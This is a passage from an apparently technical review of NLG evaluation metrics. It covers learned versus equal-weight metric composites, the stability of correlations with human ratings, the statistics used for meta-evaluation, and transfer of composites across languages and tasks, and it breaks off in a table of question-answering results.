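The search had over 150,000 rated translations, so a shortage of ratings can't explain this result. But the strongest candidates, COMET, XCOMET and MetricX-23, probably share many errors because, according to Anugraha and colleagues, all three were trained on human ratings from WMT. MetricX-23 was also trained on some of the 2020 and 2021 ratings that the search used to set the weights, which may be why the search gave it so much weight.

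In the 2024 WMT task, MetaMetrics-MT ranked first among metrics that use reference translations, scoring 0.725 against 0.721 for MetricX-24. The comparison didn't include an equal-weight average, so it can't separate the benefit of learning the weights from the benefit of combining metrics.

Learned weights did much better on summaries. On SummEval, XGBoost raised the average τ from 0.151 to 0.210, though some of that gain may come from its decision trees, which can represent rules that a weighted sum can't. Bayesian optimisation is the fairer comparison because it also produces a weighted sum, and it reached 0.174. It is unclear whether the learned combinations and the simple averages used the same metrics, because the paper's table of running times includes the LLM-based metrics in the times for the simple averages.

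Even the better figure is low compared with the 0.422 that G-Eval, the GPT-4 judge, reached alone. XGBoost raised this to 0.447 by combining G-Eval with UniEval, another learned evaluator. Winata and colleagues do not report an equal-weight average of those two, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the 0.025 gain depended on learning how to combine them.

The faithfulness results fit the formula's prediction about unequal metrics. The equal-weight average of all the metrics scored 0.226, well below SummaQA alone (0.330), while Bayesian optimisation scored 0.356. For question answering, the equal-weight average (0.449) was also worse than the best single metric, METEOR (0.494), and Bayesian optimisation (0.512) was slightly better than METEOR.

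On RewardBench, the composites combined reward models, which developers train to score chatbot answers. Fitting the weights to about 125,000 preference pairs with Bayesian optimisation raised accuracy by one percentage point over equal weights. Most of the gain came from the "Chat Hard" category, where accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.2%. Accuracy on safety fell from 90.8% to 90.7%. The best single model in the composite scored 92.9%, so equal weighting was again slightly worse than using one good model.

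The equal-weight baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. The rescaled scores did not all have the same spread, so some metrics influenced the average more than others, and the learned weights may partly correct for this. Converting the scores to z-scores before averaging would have made a stronger baseline.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Psychologists studied the same question decades earlier. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are optimally fitted to the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. Dawes mainly compared improper models with expert intuition, which they usually beat, but he also compared equal weights with regression. The table shows correlations with the outcome for three sets of real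 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On new cases, regression predicted worse than equal weights for both groups of students and clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. But about 18 per predictor was not enough for the faculty ratings, where regression was fit to half of the 111 students.

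Part of the explanation is what Dawes called the "flat maximum". Weights close to the best ones produce almost the same predictions. His example compares X + 2Y with 2X + Y. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the two totals still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.6, as automatic metrics easily might, the totals correlate at 0.95, so finding the right weights would improve predictions little.

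The rest of the explanation is that fitted weights contain error. Collins's *Model complexity* describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased because they are almost never exactly right, but unlike fitted weights, they do not vary from sample to sample.

In the first example above, the true correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, the metrics correlate at 0.6, and perfect weights would gain 0.012 over equal ones. Suppose a developer with 50 ratings measures 0.45 and 0.47, an ordinary amount of error for a sample that small. The fit then gives the weaker metric slightly more weight, and the composite's true correlation is 0.498, just below the 0.503 from equal weights. If the developer is less lucky and measures 0.40 and 0.50, it falls to 0.467, a loss of 0.036 compared with equal weights and three times what perfect weights would gain.

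The question-answering results show a similar pattern when separated by dataset:

| Dataset | Rated answers for fitting | Equal weights | Bayesian optimisation | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4,528 | 0.425 | 0.518 | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA | 2,906 | 0.405 | 0.448 | 0.471 |
| NarrativeQA | 150 | 0.564 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| SemEval | 90 | 0.487 | 0.464 | 0.486 |

The advantage of learned weights shrinks as the ratings run out, and on SemEval it disappears. There the search kept twelve metrics on the strength of 90 ratings, and five of the twelve were scores for qualities of computer code, such as readability and style. SemEval's questions are about everyday situations, so the search was very probably fitting noise. ROUGE alone scored 0.521. (The datasets differ in other ways too, and versions of XGBoost restricted to fewer metrics did beat equal weights on SemEval, with a τ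 of up to 0.513.)

Equal weighting also depends on how the variables are chosen and prepared. Dawes standardised the variables first, and relied on experts to choose relevant ones and to know whether each should raise or lower the score. When a variable is counted in the wrong direction, learned weights can do much better than equal weights, as they probably did for Joty and colleagues' composite that included TERRORCAT.

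The choice of metrics matters even when ratings are plentiful. Ryan and colleagues refitted MetaMetrics' XGBoost method with its original set of metrics, and it scored below the best single metric from their own bank on all five tasks. On chatbot answers, a task with over 20,000 rated items, it scored 0.204 against 0.327. A likely reason is that the original metrics were chosen for other tasks and lacked information relevant to these, which no weighting can recover.

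Remus and Jenicke also objected in 1978 that a correlation doesn't account for some mistakes being more serious than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best few candidates from a list, which requires only a good ranking. His reply works for choosing between two translation systems, but it is less convincing for labelling chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. There, missing a harmful response may be much worse than raising a false alarm, and a composite with a slightly higher correlation could still miss more harm.

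### Metrics that repeat one another

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) examined how varied the available metrics are, which is important if variety among metrics matters more than tuning. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* covers nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations, with more than 270,000 scores in total. For each pair of metrics, they computed the share of system pairs that the two metrics ranked in opposite orders, averaged over the test items, and called this share complementarity.

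Two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of system pairs on average (τ = 0.60), and an automatic metric and a human rating disagreed on 35% (τ = 0.30). Two human ratings of different qualities, such as readability and content, disagreed on only 16% (τ = 0.68). Here τ is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in disagreement.

The team then trained XGBoost to predict each human rating from all the automatic metrics. On held-out data, the correlation between its predictions and the human rating rarely exceeded 0.4. The other human ratings were better predictors, and adding the automatic metrics to them hardly improved the predictions.

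A formula from Dawes shows why piling up similar metrics leads to a ceiling. If M standardised metrics have an average correlation r with human ratings and an average correlation c with one another, their equal-weight sum has a correlation of

R = M·r / √(M + M(M − 1)·c).

As M grows, R approaches r / √c. With r = 0.30 and c = 0.60, five metrics reach 0.36, twenty reach 0.38, and no number of them can exceed 0.39. The match with the observed limit of about 0.4 is only rough, because the formula is for Pearson's r, while the values used for r and c are Kendall correlations from a somewhat different comparison. With c = 0.20, twenty metrics that are individually just as weak would reach 0.61.

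Colombo and colleagues concluded that developers should design new metrics to differ from existing ones as well as to agree with people. Agreement with people is essential, because a metric that returns random numbers also differs from every other metric, and adding it at equal weight to one with a correlation of 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.35.

The comparison with human ratings also needs care. The team explains the close agreement between human ratings by saying that good systems tend to be good at everything. Another possibility is that a rater's general impression of a text influences every score that person gives it. Part of the agreement would then come from the rater's habits, which we shouldn't expect an automatic metric to reproduce.

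The 2022 finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore but no LLM judges. On SummEval, one of the nine datasets, the LLM judge G-Eval did better alone than any weighting of the older metrics. Its τ of 0.422 is twice what XGBoost obtained by combining fourteen of them.

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) tested 32 metrics, including LLM judges, on a task in which a model rewrites one text in the style of another. Three people rated each rewrite for style, factual accuracy, usability and unwanted content carried over from the style example, in ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili. The study fitted a regression to predict the human ratings from each metric or group of metrics and tested it on held-out data, in addition to reporting correlations. Each regression was scored on a scale from the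 performance of a constant guess to the level of agreement among the human raters.

LLM judges had clearly higher correlations with the ratings than other metrics did. After calibration by regression, however, simpler metrics based on word overlap or text embeddings captured style at least as well as the strongest judges. Combining metrics helped most on style, where the composite scored about twice as high as the best single metric. Because the single metrics were weak on style, even a doubled score can fall well short of human agreement. The composite was compared with a single metric rather than an equal-weight average, so the gain supports combining metrics more than it supports learning their weights.

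Jangra and de Wynter test whether a metric adds something new by measuring how much R², the share of variance explained, rises when it joins another metric. In the two-metric example at the start of this section, the second metric has a correlation of 0.4 with the human ratings. Adding it raises R² by 0.016 if its correlation with the first metric is 0.6, and by 0.094 if that correlation is 0.2. A developer who ranked candidate metrics only by their correlation with human ratings would miss this difference.

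## Why correlations with human ratings are unstable

All the methods of learning weights start from the measured agreement between metrics and human ratings. If using different systems, sentences or raters would change that agreement, it would also change the weights.

### Too few systems

Suppose a metric's average scores for 12 translation systems have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human ratings. Another 12 systems would give another figure. The usual way to estimate how far it might differ is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of systems, n:

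z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3).

For r = 0.80, Fisher's z is 1.099, and with 12 systems its standard error is 1/√9 = 0.333. The 95% interval for z is 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 0.445 to 1.752. The tanh function converts these limits back to correlations of 0.42 and 0.94, so the metric could be mediocre or excellent. With 48 systems, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88. For Kendall's τ, the standard error of z is √0.437 / √(n − 4), so a τ of 0.60 over 12 systems has an interval of 0.23 to 0.82, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 62% to 91%.

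The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which is often untrue. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, computes the correlation, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) points out that one can redraw the systems, the input articles or both, and that the interval measures a different kind of variation in each case. For example, redrawing only the articles shows how the correlation would vary if the same systems were tested on other articles.

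To compare the methods, they randomly split the systems and articles of three datasets in half. They computed a 95% interval for one metric's system-level Pearson correlation on the first half and checked whether it contained the metric's correlation on the second half. The table shows how often it did over 1,000 splits.

| Summaries | Systems | Fisher | Redraw systems | Redraw articles | Redraw both |
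|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 58 | 72% | 76% | 58% | 82% |
| SummEval | 16 | 87% | 81% | 70% | 98% |
| REALSumm | 25 | 85% | 80% | 68% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues wanted 95% of intervals to contain the correlation measured on the second half of the data, and they recommended redrawing both systems and articles. That target is too high, because the correlation on the second half has sampling error of its own. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the result from a second sample of equal size only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, the Fisher interval did reasonably well on SummEval and REALSumm, while redrawing both gave intervals wider than necessary on those datasets. Redrawing only the articles gave intervals that were too narrow on all three datasets. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of systems, and rating more articles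 doesn't reduce that part.

The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the interval for system-level τ ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the second interval means that ROUGE-2 could be misordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs, although they thought the extremes unlikely.

Two metrics with overlapping confidence intervals may still differ reliably, because both are evaluated on the same summaries and share much of the sampling error. A permutation test accounts for this by standardising the two metrics' scores, swapping them at random for about half of the summaries, and recomputing the difference between their correlations with human ratings. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, the observed difference is probably not due to chance.

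Deutsch and colleagues checked how well such tests detect a known difference by comparing ROUGE-1 with a deliberately damaged version that used only a random share of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference most often, while Williams' test, then the usual choice in machine translation, almost never did. Williams' test needs high correlations to have much power. Among 231 pairs of metrics for German to English at WMT 2019, where correlations averaged 0.9, it found 81 significant differences, but only 3 after the team shifted the average to 0.6. On the real summaries, only BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference, beat ROUGE in several settings. That ranking is outdated because it predates LLM judges, but the size of the confidence intervals depends on the number of systems for newer metrics too.

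Running the metrics on more text than people have rated can make the estimated correlations more precise without collecting more human ratings. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) scored each system on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that raters had seen. This reduced the sampling variance of the metric scores by about 99%. With the systems held fixed, confidence intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. The human rankings of the systems still varied with the choice of articles, and rankings from two random sets of 100 articles correlated with a τ of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

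When few systems are compared, metrics also tie in their correlation with human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared 35 metrics on the 17 Japanese-to-English systems from WMT 2023 and found only 13 distinct values of system-level τ. A permutation test found a significant difference between metrics in 272 of the 595 pairs when agreement was measured by τ, 338 by soft pairwise accuracy and 389 by Pearson's r. The paper proposes a measure that separates 500 pairs, but it estimates how much human annotation a metric can save, not how closely the metric agrees with human ratings.

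### Outliers and the range of quality

An invented example illustrates Mathur and colleagues' warning about outlying systems. Five systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a metric gives them 61, 60, 59, 58 and 62. Pearson's r is exactly 0, and the metric orders 4 of the 10 pairs correctly. Adding a very poor system that scores 40 on both raises Pearson's r to 0.98, although the metric is no better at telling the original five apart. Spearman's ρ rises from 0 to 0.43 and pairwise accuracy from 40% to 60%. Measures based on order limit the effect of an outlier but don't remove it, since every comparison with a very poor system is easy.

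An outlier can also lower a correlation. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) collected human ratings of programs that correct learners' English. They started with a base set of 12 systems, then added either the uncorrected sentences, treated as one more system, or two sets of fluent rewrites, one by human experts and one by GPT-3.5. The table gives system-level Pearson correlations.

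| Metric | 12 systems | With uncorrected text | With fluent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.239 |
| ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.925 | −0.502 |
| GLEU | 0.847 | 0.957 | −0.039 |
| SOME | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.931 |

M² and ERRANT compare a system's edits with those in a reference correction. Uncorrected text contains no edits, so it gets the lowest possible score, and the raters also put it last. The raters put the fluent rewrites first, but these contain many edits that are in no reference, so M² and ERRANT score them badly. GLEU, a variant of BLEU, also scores them badly. SOME, a language model fitted to human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning, gave the rewrites high scores.

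Kobayashi and colleagues recommend reporting the 12-system result as a baseline and adding the fluent rewrites as a separate test. This is better than just deleting outliers. The uncorrected text makes every metric look good and is of little use to developers, but the rewrites expose a failure on the kind of output that language models produce. Giving M² 14 more reference corrections, three of them fluent, raised its correlation only from −0.239 to −0.149.

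Even without outliers, a correlation depends on how much the systems differ in quality. Suppose a metric's score equals true quality plus an error of constant size, and its correlation with quality is 0.90. If the next set of systems has half the spread in quality, the correlation falls to 0.72. With a third of the spread, it falls to 0.57. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because the metric's errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect shrink.

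Kobayashi and colleagues sorted their 12 systems by human rank and computed correlations for each run of four neighbours, then for each run of eight. With four systems, Pearson's r swung between positive and negative for most metrics. With eight, it was fairly steady. M², ERRANT and GLEU were often uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the ratings, while SOME held up best. Part of the swing must be chance, because for four systems with an r of 0.80, the Fisher interval runs from −0.70 to almost 1.00. These results show that a metric's success on a broad set of systems is weak evidence about close competitors, but they can't separate the effect of a narrow range from that of a small sample.

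Developers usually compare systems that perform similarly. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) surveyed summarisation papers and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then computed τ only on pairs of systems whose scores differed by less than a set amount. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, the best estimate of the correlation with human judgement was close to zero. BERTScore and QAEval also did much worse on close pairs than on all pairs. This test matches how people use metrics, but it includes few pairs, so its estimates are less precise than those computed on all pairs.

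How outputs are chosen for rating has a similar effect. Correlations on REALSumm are generally higher than on SummEval, and their confidence intervals are narrower. The REALSumm team chose summaries that covered the full range of automatic scores, while the SummEval team chose theirs at random. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the mix of good and bad summaries made REALSumm easier. REALSumm also has nine more systems, which by itself would narrow the intervals.

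### Grouping and ties

When researchers correlate metric scores with human ratings of single outputs, they must choose whether to pool all scores or compare only outputs for the same input. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose two systems each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. Humans give the two translations of the easy sentence 90 and 80, and the two of the hard sentence 50 and 40. A metric gives the same translations 85 and 88, and 45 and 48. Pearson's r over the four pooled pairs of scores is 0.95, yet the metric scores the worse translation higher for both sentences. The pooled correlation is high because humans and the metric both give lower scores to the hard sentence, which doesn't help in choosing between the systems.

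Grouping by input removes this problem, but the groups are small enough that a single translation can determine the correlation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) notes that each input usually has fewer than 30 translations. If all but one are perfect and that one has a trivial error, its score is an extreme outlier, and the correlation for that input depends entirely on it.

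Kendall's τ avoids the problem of outliers but handles ties poorly. Under MQM, two translations without errors both score 0, while a metric that returns decimals might give them 0.842 and 0.841. Ordinary τ gives the metric no credit for rating them almost equally. WMT addresses this with tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and counts a correctly predicted tie as a success. However, like τ, the resulting accuracy ignores the size of a difference, so a preference based on one minor punctuation error counts as much as one based on a serious mistranslation.

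DiIanni and Deutsch propose a compromise called Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every two translations of the same sentence, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, counting each pair in both directions. It pools these differences over all sentences and computes a single Pearson correlation. In the two-sentence example, both sentences give a human difference of +10 with a metric difference of −3, and −10 with +3 in the other direction, so the correlation is −1.

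The ranking of metrics changes considerably with the statistic used to compare them with human ratings. The table shows the ranks of six of the 26 metrics that DiIanni and Deutsch compared on English-to-German translation at WMT 2024.

| Metric | Pearson by sentence | Pooled Pearson | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MetaMetrics-MT without references | 19 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
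| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MetricX-24 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sentinel: translation only | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentinel: source only | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

The last metric uses only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score, yet it still ranks 13th by pooled Pearson correlation. The MetaMetrics composite that uses references stays in the top three, but the first two columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether to choose its reference-free version over the alternatives.

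PDP does best by its developers' standards. It ranks the sentinels low, and on English-to-German data from 2023 it ranked two further rounds of human ratings first and second, while accuracy with tie calibration ranked them fifth and eighth. It was also less sensitive to random noise in the scores but more sensitive to a single extreme score, so DiIanni and Deutsch suggest clipping such scores. Their tests assume that a good statistic should rank human ratings at the top and fluency-based metrics low. This is reasonable for translation, but it makes the choice of statistic depend on a view of what a metric should detect.

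In their 2024 comparison of twelve correlation measures, Gao and colleagues tested stability more directly. They split the inputs of 30 datasets into random halves, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and computed τ between the two rankings. Pooled Pearson gave the most repeatable rankings, with an average τ of 0.774, followed by Pearson by input at 0.768. System-level Pearson had an average τ of 0.698, and system-level Spearman 0.485. About 11% of metric pairs change order between halves under pooled Pearson, compared with about 26% under system-level Spearman. Repeatability alone isn't enough reason to choose pooled Pearson, because it also rewards a metric for detecting which sentences are hard. Pearson by input doesn't have this flaw and is nearly as repeatable.

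The team also found that an LLM judge's correlation with human ratings depends on how finely it scores. A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 5 produces many ties. Averaging several answers to the same prompt gives intermediate values, and most Pearson and Spearman correlations rose as the team increased the number of answers from one to ten. System-level measures and Kendall's τ hardly changed. Some of the rise may reflect better judgements, because averaging reduces random variation. But comparing a judge sampled once with another sampled ten times compares the sampling as well as the models.

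### Noise in the human ratings

If the ratings contain random error, even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with them. The highest correlation it can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which here means the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. With a reliability of 0.64, this limit is 0.80, and a metric with a measured correlation of 0.48 would have a true correlation of 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. Averaging three such ratings of each output raises the reliability to 0.84 and the limit to 0.92. Dividing by the limit corrects only for random error. If all the raters prefer long answers, for example, their ratings will look reliable, and a metric that gives long answers higher scores can correlate highly with them.

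Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured the effect for 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2016 to 2019. They resampled the human judgements to estimate how often the system that humans rated higher would change. Even a metric that always ranked the truly better system higher would have differed from WMT's human verdicts on about 5% of pairs. BERTScore differed on 10.2% and BLEU on 14.1%.

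Wei and Jia estimate that rating noise accounts for only 0.3 of the 10.2 percentage points of BERTScore's error. Limited test text accounts for 1.3 points, and the other 8.6 come from bias, meaning pairs that BERTScore would get wrong even with unlimited text and noiseless ratings. Rating noise matters mostly for pairs of nearly equal systems. BERTScore is often close to guessing on these pairs too, and a guess is wrong half the time whether or not the human verdict is correct. Better ratings would therefore do little for these metrics' measured accuracy at the system level. This does not hold for single sentences, where the noise is not averaged over thousands of judgements.

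The same analysis shows how a biased metric can be more useful than a small human sample. Suppose two systems differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/100) = 3.5 points, and the human average is higher for the worse system 39% of the time. With 600 ratings per system, this still happens 24% of the time. A metric run on a large test set gives almost the same result every time. If it ranks 80% of such close pairs correctly, it is more accurate than 600 human ratings per system, which give the correct ranking 76% of the time.

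On the WMT data, Wei and Jia found that BERTScore's average accuracy matched that of about 600 human judgements per system. They also estimated that reliably detecting a 1-point difference takes at least 10,000 judgements per comparison, even if the annotator makes no random errors. At WMT 2019, the top five Chinese-to-English systems were within 3 points of one another.

These figures come from older systems and metrics, and they depend on the raters, a mixture of crowd workers and researchers, having been right on average. That is doubtful, because Freitag and colleagues' professional translators later disagreed with WMT's own ratings for 2020. The comparison is also an average over many pairs, so it can hide a metric's bias against one particular system. If a small sample of human ratings ranks the wrong system higher, more ratings will eventually correct it, but if the metric is biased,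 more text will only make the wrong result look more certain.

### What the raters assess

Even consistent raters can produce different rankings when asked to judge different things. Kobayashi and colleagues had the same three people assess grammatical corrections by judging each edit and by ranking whole sentences. One system's correction of a garbled question, "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?", tied for first place on its edits but came last as a sentence, presumably because it didn't suit the context. For single sentences, agreement between the two methods was low, with a kappa of 0.36. At the system level it was 0.83, but the metric M² still correlated more strongly with the edit-based ranking of systems (Pearson 0.791) than with the sentence-based one (0.658).

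Sometimes the question stays the same but the systems change what the answer measures. An MQM score adds up errors of adequacy, which distort the source's meaning, and errors of fluency, which make the translation ungrammatical or unnatural. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, show that the kind of error that varies more between systems dominates the human ranking. They describe the balance with

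β = (variance of adequacy scores) / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores).

Suppose adequacy scores have a standard deviation of 3 across systems, fluency scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then β is 9/10. A metric that measured adequacy perfectly and ignored fluency would have a correlation of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with the total, while a perfect fluency metric would have a correlation of 0.32. If the two standard deviations were swapped in another set of systems, the correlations would swap too, even with the same raters, instructions and metrics.

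Shayegh and Kazemi let users adjust the balance by weighting some systems more than others in the comparison. For a chosen balance β, their algorithm finds the system weights w that produce it with the smallest sum of squares, Σw², which keeps the weights as equal as possible. The effective number of systems is 1/Σw². It equals the actual number of systems when all weights are equal and falls as the weight concentrates on a few, so users can tell from a low value that they have pushed β too far. If no system in the data is much better at one quality than at the other, little adjustment is possible.

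When Shayegh and Kazemi varied β for several versions of MetricX and XCOMET, the ranking of the metrics changed repeatedly on the 2023 Chinese to English dataset but stayed largely stable on the 2024 English to German dataset. They picked these two datasets as contrasting cases, so the results don't show how common either pattern is. Fixing β doesn't solve the wider problem, because metric rankings also shifted when they removed systems at random, mostly for reasons other than the balance of adequacy and fluency.

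### Consequences for fitted weights

All of these sources of variation can affect a composite's weights. In grammatical error correction, for example, a developer who weighted GLEU and SOME by their correlations with the sentence-based ratings would weight them almost equally on the 12 base systems (0.847 and 0.892). Adding the two sets of fluent rewrites changes the correlations to −0.039 and 0.931, which would give GLEU a slightly negative weight, close to zero.

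Sampling error also affects the estimated weights. The earlier pair of metrics has true correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the ratings and 0.6 with each other, so the true regression weights on standardised scores are 0.41 and 0.16. Each estimated weight has a standard error of about √(1.15 / (n − 3)) for n independent ratings.

| Ratings | 95% range, first weight | 95% range, second weight | Chance that the weaker metric gets more weight |
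|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 to 0.71 | −0.15 to 0.46 | 19% |
| 200 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.22 | below 0.1% |

Real ratings are rarely independent. SummEval's 1,600 rated summaries come from 16 systems and 100 articles, so they carry less information about new systems and articles than 1,600 unrelated ratings would. The ranges for real composites are therefore probably wider than they would be with the same number of independent ratings.

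A direct measurement of weight stability would redraw the systems and inputs many times, refit the weights each time and report how much they changed. The studies above redraw data to test correlations and rankings of metrics, but none refits a composite's weights. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, the MetaMetrics searches kept different metrics even though they used much the same candidates and years of ratings.

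Because of Dawes's flat maximum, unstable weights don't always make a composite inaccurate, but they are unreliable measures of each metric's importance. Developers can check both the stability of the weights and the accuracy of the composite by refitting it on each bootstrap sample and scoring it, alongside an equal-weight average, on the systems and inputs that the sample left out. If the learned weights predict the ratings better than equal weights on only slightly more than half of the samples, the ratings are weak evidence for preferring them.

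## How weighted scores and LLM judges hold up across languages and tasks

Refitting weights on bootstrap samples tests them only on the same kind of data, but developers often use a composite metric for a language or task in which nobody has rated any outputs. This can fail in three ways. Weights fitted on English-to-German translations may rank Japanese-to-Chinese ones badly. They may rank them well but on a different scale, so that a score of 0.8 means a good translation for one language pair and a poor one for the other. Or some of the component metrics may not work in the new language at all, so their weights should be zero.

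### New language pairs

Winata and colleagues fitted MetaMetrics for translation on three language pairs (Chinese to English, English to German and English to Russian) and tested it on three others. For English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, the WMT 2024 organisers gave each metric one score, the average of its segment-level accuracy and system-level soft pairwise accuracy.

| Test | MetaMetrics (Bayesian optimisation) | Best existing metric | Equal weights |
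|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew–English, system-level Pearson | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Hebrew–English, segment-level Pearson | 0.546 | 0.556 | 0.546 |
| Hebrew–English, segment-level accuracy | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.588 |
| English–Spanish, average | 0.745 | 0.744 | not reported |
| Japanese–Chinese, average | 0.717 | 0.718 | not reported |

Winata and colleagues conclude that their approach outperforms all existing metrics on these pairs, but in the table it does so in only two of five rows, by 0.004 and 0.001. They report results for the XGBoost version only on Hebrew, where it has the highest score on both Pearson correlations (0.957 and 0.557) but a segment-level accuracy of 0.574, below several existing metrics.

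Applying the weights to Hebrew caused no visible drop in performance, but this is a weak test of transfer because the weights were no better than equal weights there or on German and Chinese. A stronger test would also fit weights on Hebrew-to-English ratings and measure how much worse the transferred weights perform.

The results for single metrics suggest that the best weights differ between language pairs. COMET scored about the same as MetricX-24 for English to Spanish (0.744 against 0.742) but far lower for Japanese to Chinese (0.636 against 0.718). A composite that relied heavily on COMET would probably have done badly on Japanese to Chinese. MetaMetrics gave most of its weight to MetricX-23, which may be why one set of weights did well on both pairs.

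All of this evidence comes from languages with plenty of data. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, the WMT data up to 2024 have MQM ratings for only seven language pairs. Winata and colleagues used six of them for fitting or testing. The seven pairs involve English, German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Japanese, so nobody could have run the same test on a language such as Hausa.

### New datasets and tasks

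Winata and colleagues also fitted composites to human ratings of image captions from two datasets. In Flickr8k-Expert, three people rated each caption from 1 to 4. In THumB, captions were rated from 1 to 5 under a detailed rubric. The team used 1,746 Flickr8k-Expert captions and 600 THumB captions for fitting, and the rest for testing. The table gives Kendall's τ on the test captions for composites that could use all the candidate metrics and for composites limited to the five that correlated best with the ratings used for fitting.

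| Version | Flickr8k, fitted on Flickr8k | Flickr8k, fitted on THumB | THumB, fitted on THumB | THumB, fitted on Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, all metrics | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.329 | 0.298 |
| Bayesian optimisation, top five | 0.655 | 0.560 | 0.277 | 0.246 |
| XGBoost, all metrics | 0.670 | 0.595 | 0.277 | 0.323 |
| XGBoost, top five | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.283 | 0.311 |

The team says that the swapped composites still outperform every individual metric, but four of the eight swapped results in the table contradict this. On Flickr8k, the best individual metric was a version of SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in reference captions. It reached 0.603, higher than three of the four swapped composites. On THumB, CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, reached 0.292, higher than one of the four.

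That comparison puts the composites at a disadvantage, though, because it uses the best single metric, chosen with hindsight. A developer with ratings only for Flickr8k would have chosen SPICE, which scores 0.170 on THumB. One with ratings only for THumB would have chosen CLIPScore, which scores 0.514 on Flickr8k. Every swapped composite beats these figures. Combining metrics therefore protected against a bad choice of metric, but without an equal-weight average for captions, we can't tell whether the learned weights contributed to that protection.

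Limiting the search to five metrics made the Bayesian weights transfer worse. The Flickr8k search kept three versions of SPICE, a version of CLIPScore that also uses references, and TIGEr. The THumB search kept BLEU, CIDEr, CLIPScore, METEOR and ROUGE, so the two sets shared no metrics. When the searches could use every metric, they selected five of the same ones, and the loss on Flickr8k fell from 0.095 to 0.026. Choosing metrics by their correlation with one dataset fits the composite to that dataset even before the weights are learned.

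XGBoost did better on THumB when fitted on Flickr8k than when fitted on THumB itself, probably because Flickr8k supplied nearly three times as many ratings. A method that needs a lot of data can do better when fitted on many ratings from a related dataset than on fewer ratings from the target dataset.

For question answering, the team ran a separate search on each of four datasets. The candidates included a reward model that scores many qualities of an answer separately, though some of these scores are intended for computer code.

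| Dataset | Ratings for fitting | Metrics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4,528 | METEOR, ROUGE-L, overall reward, verbosity |
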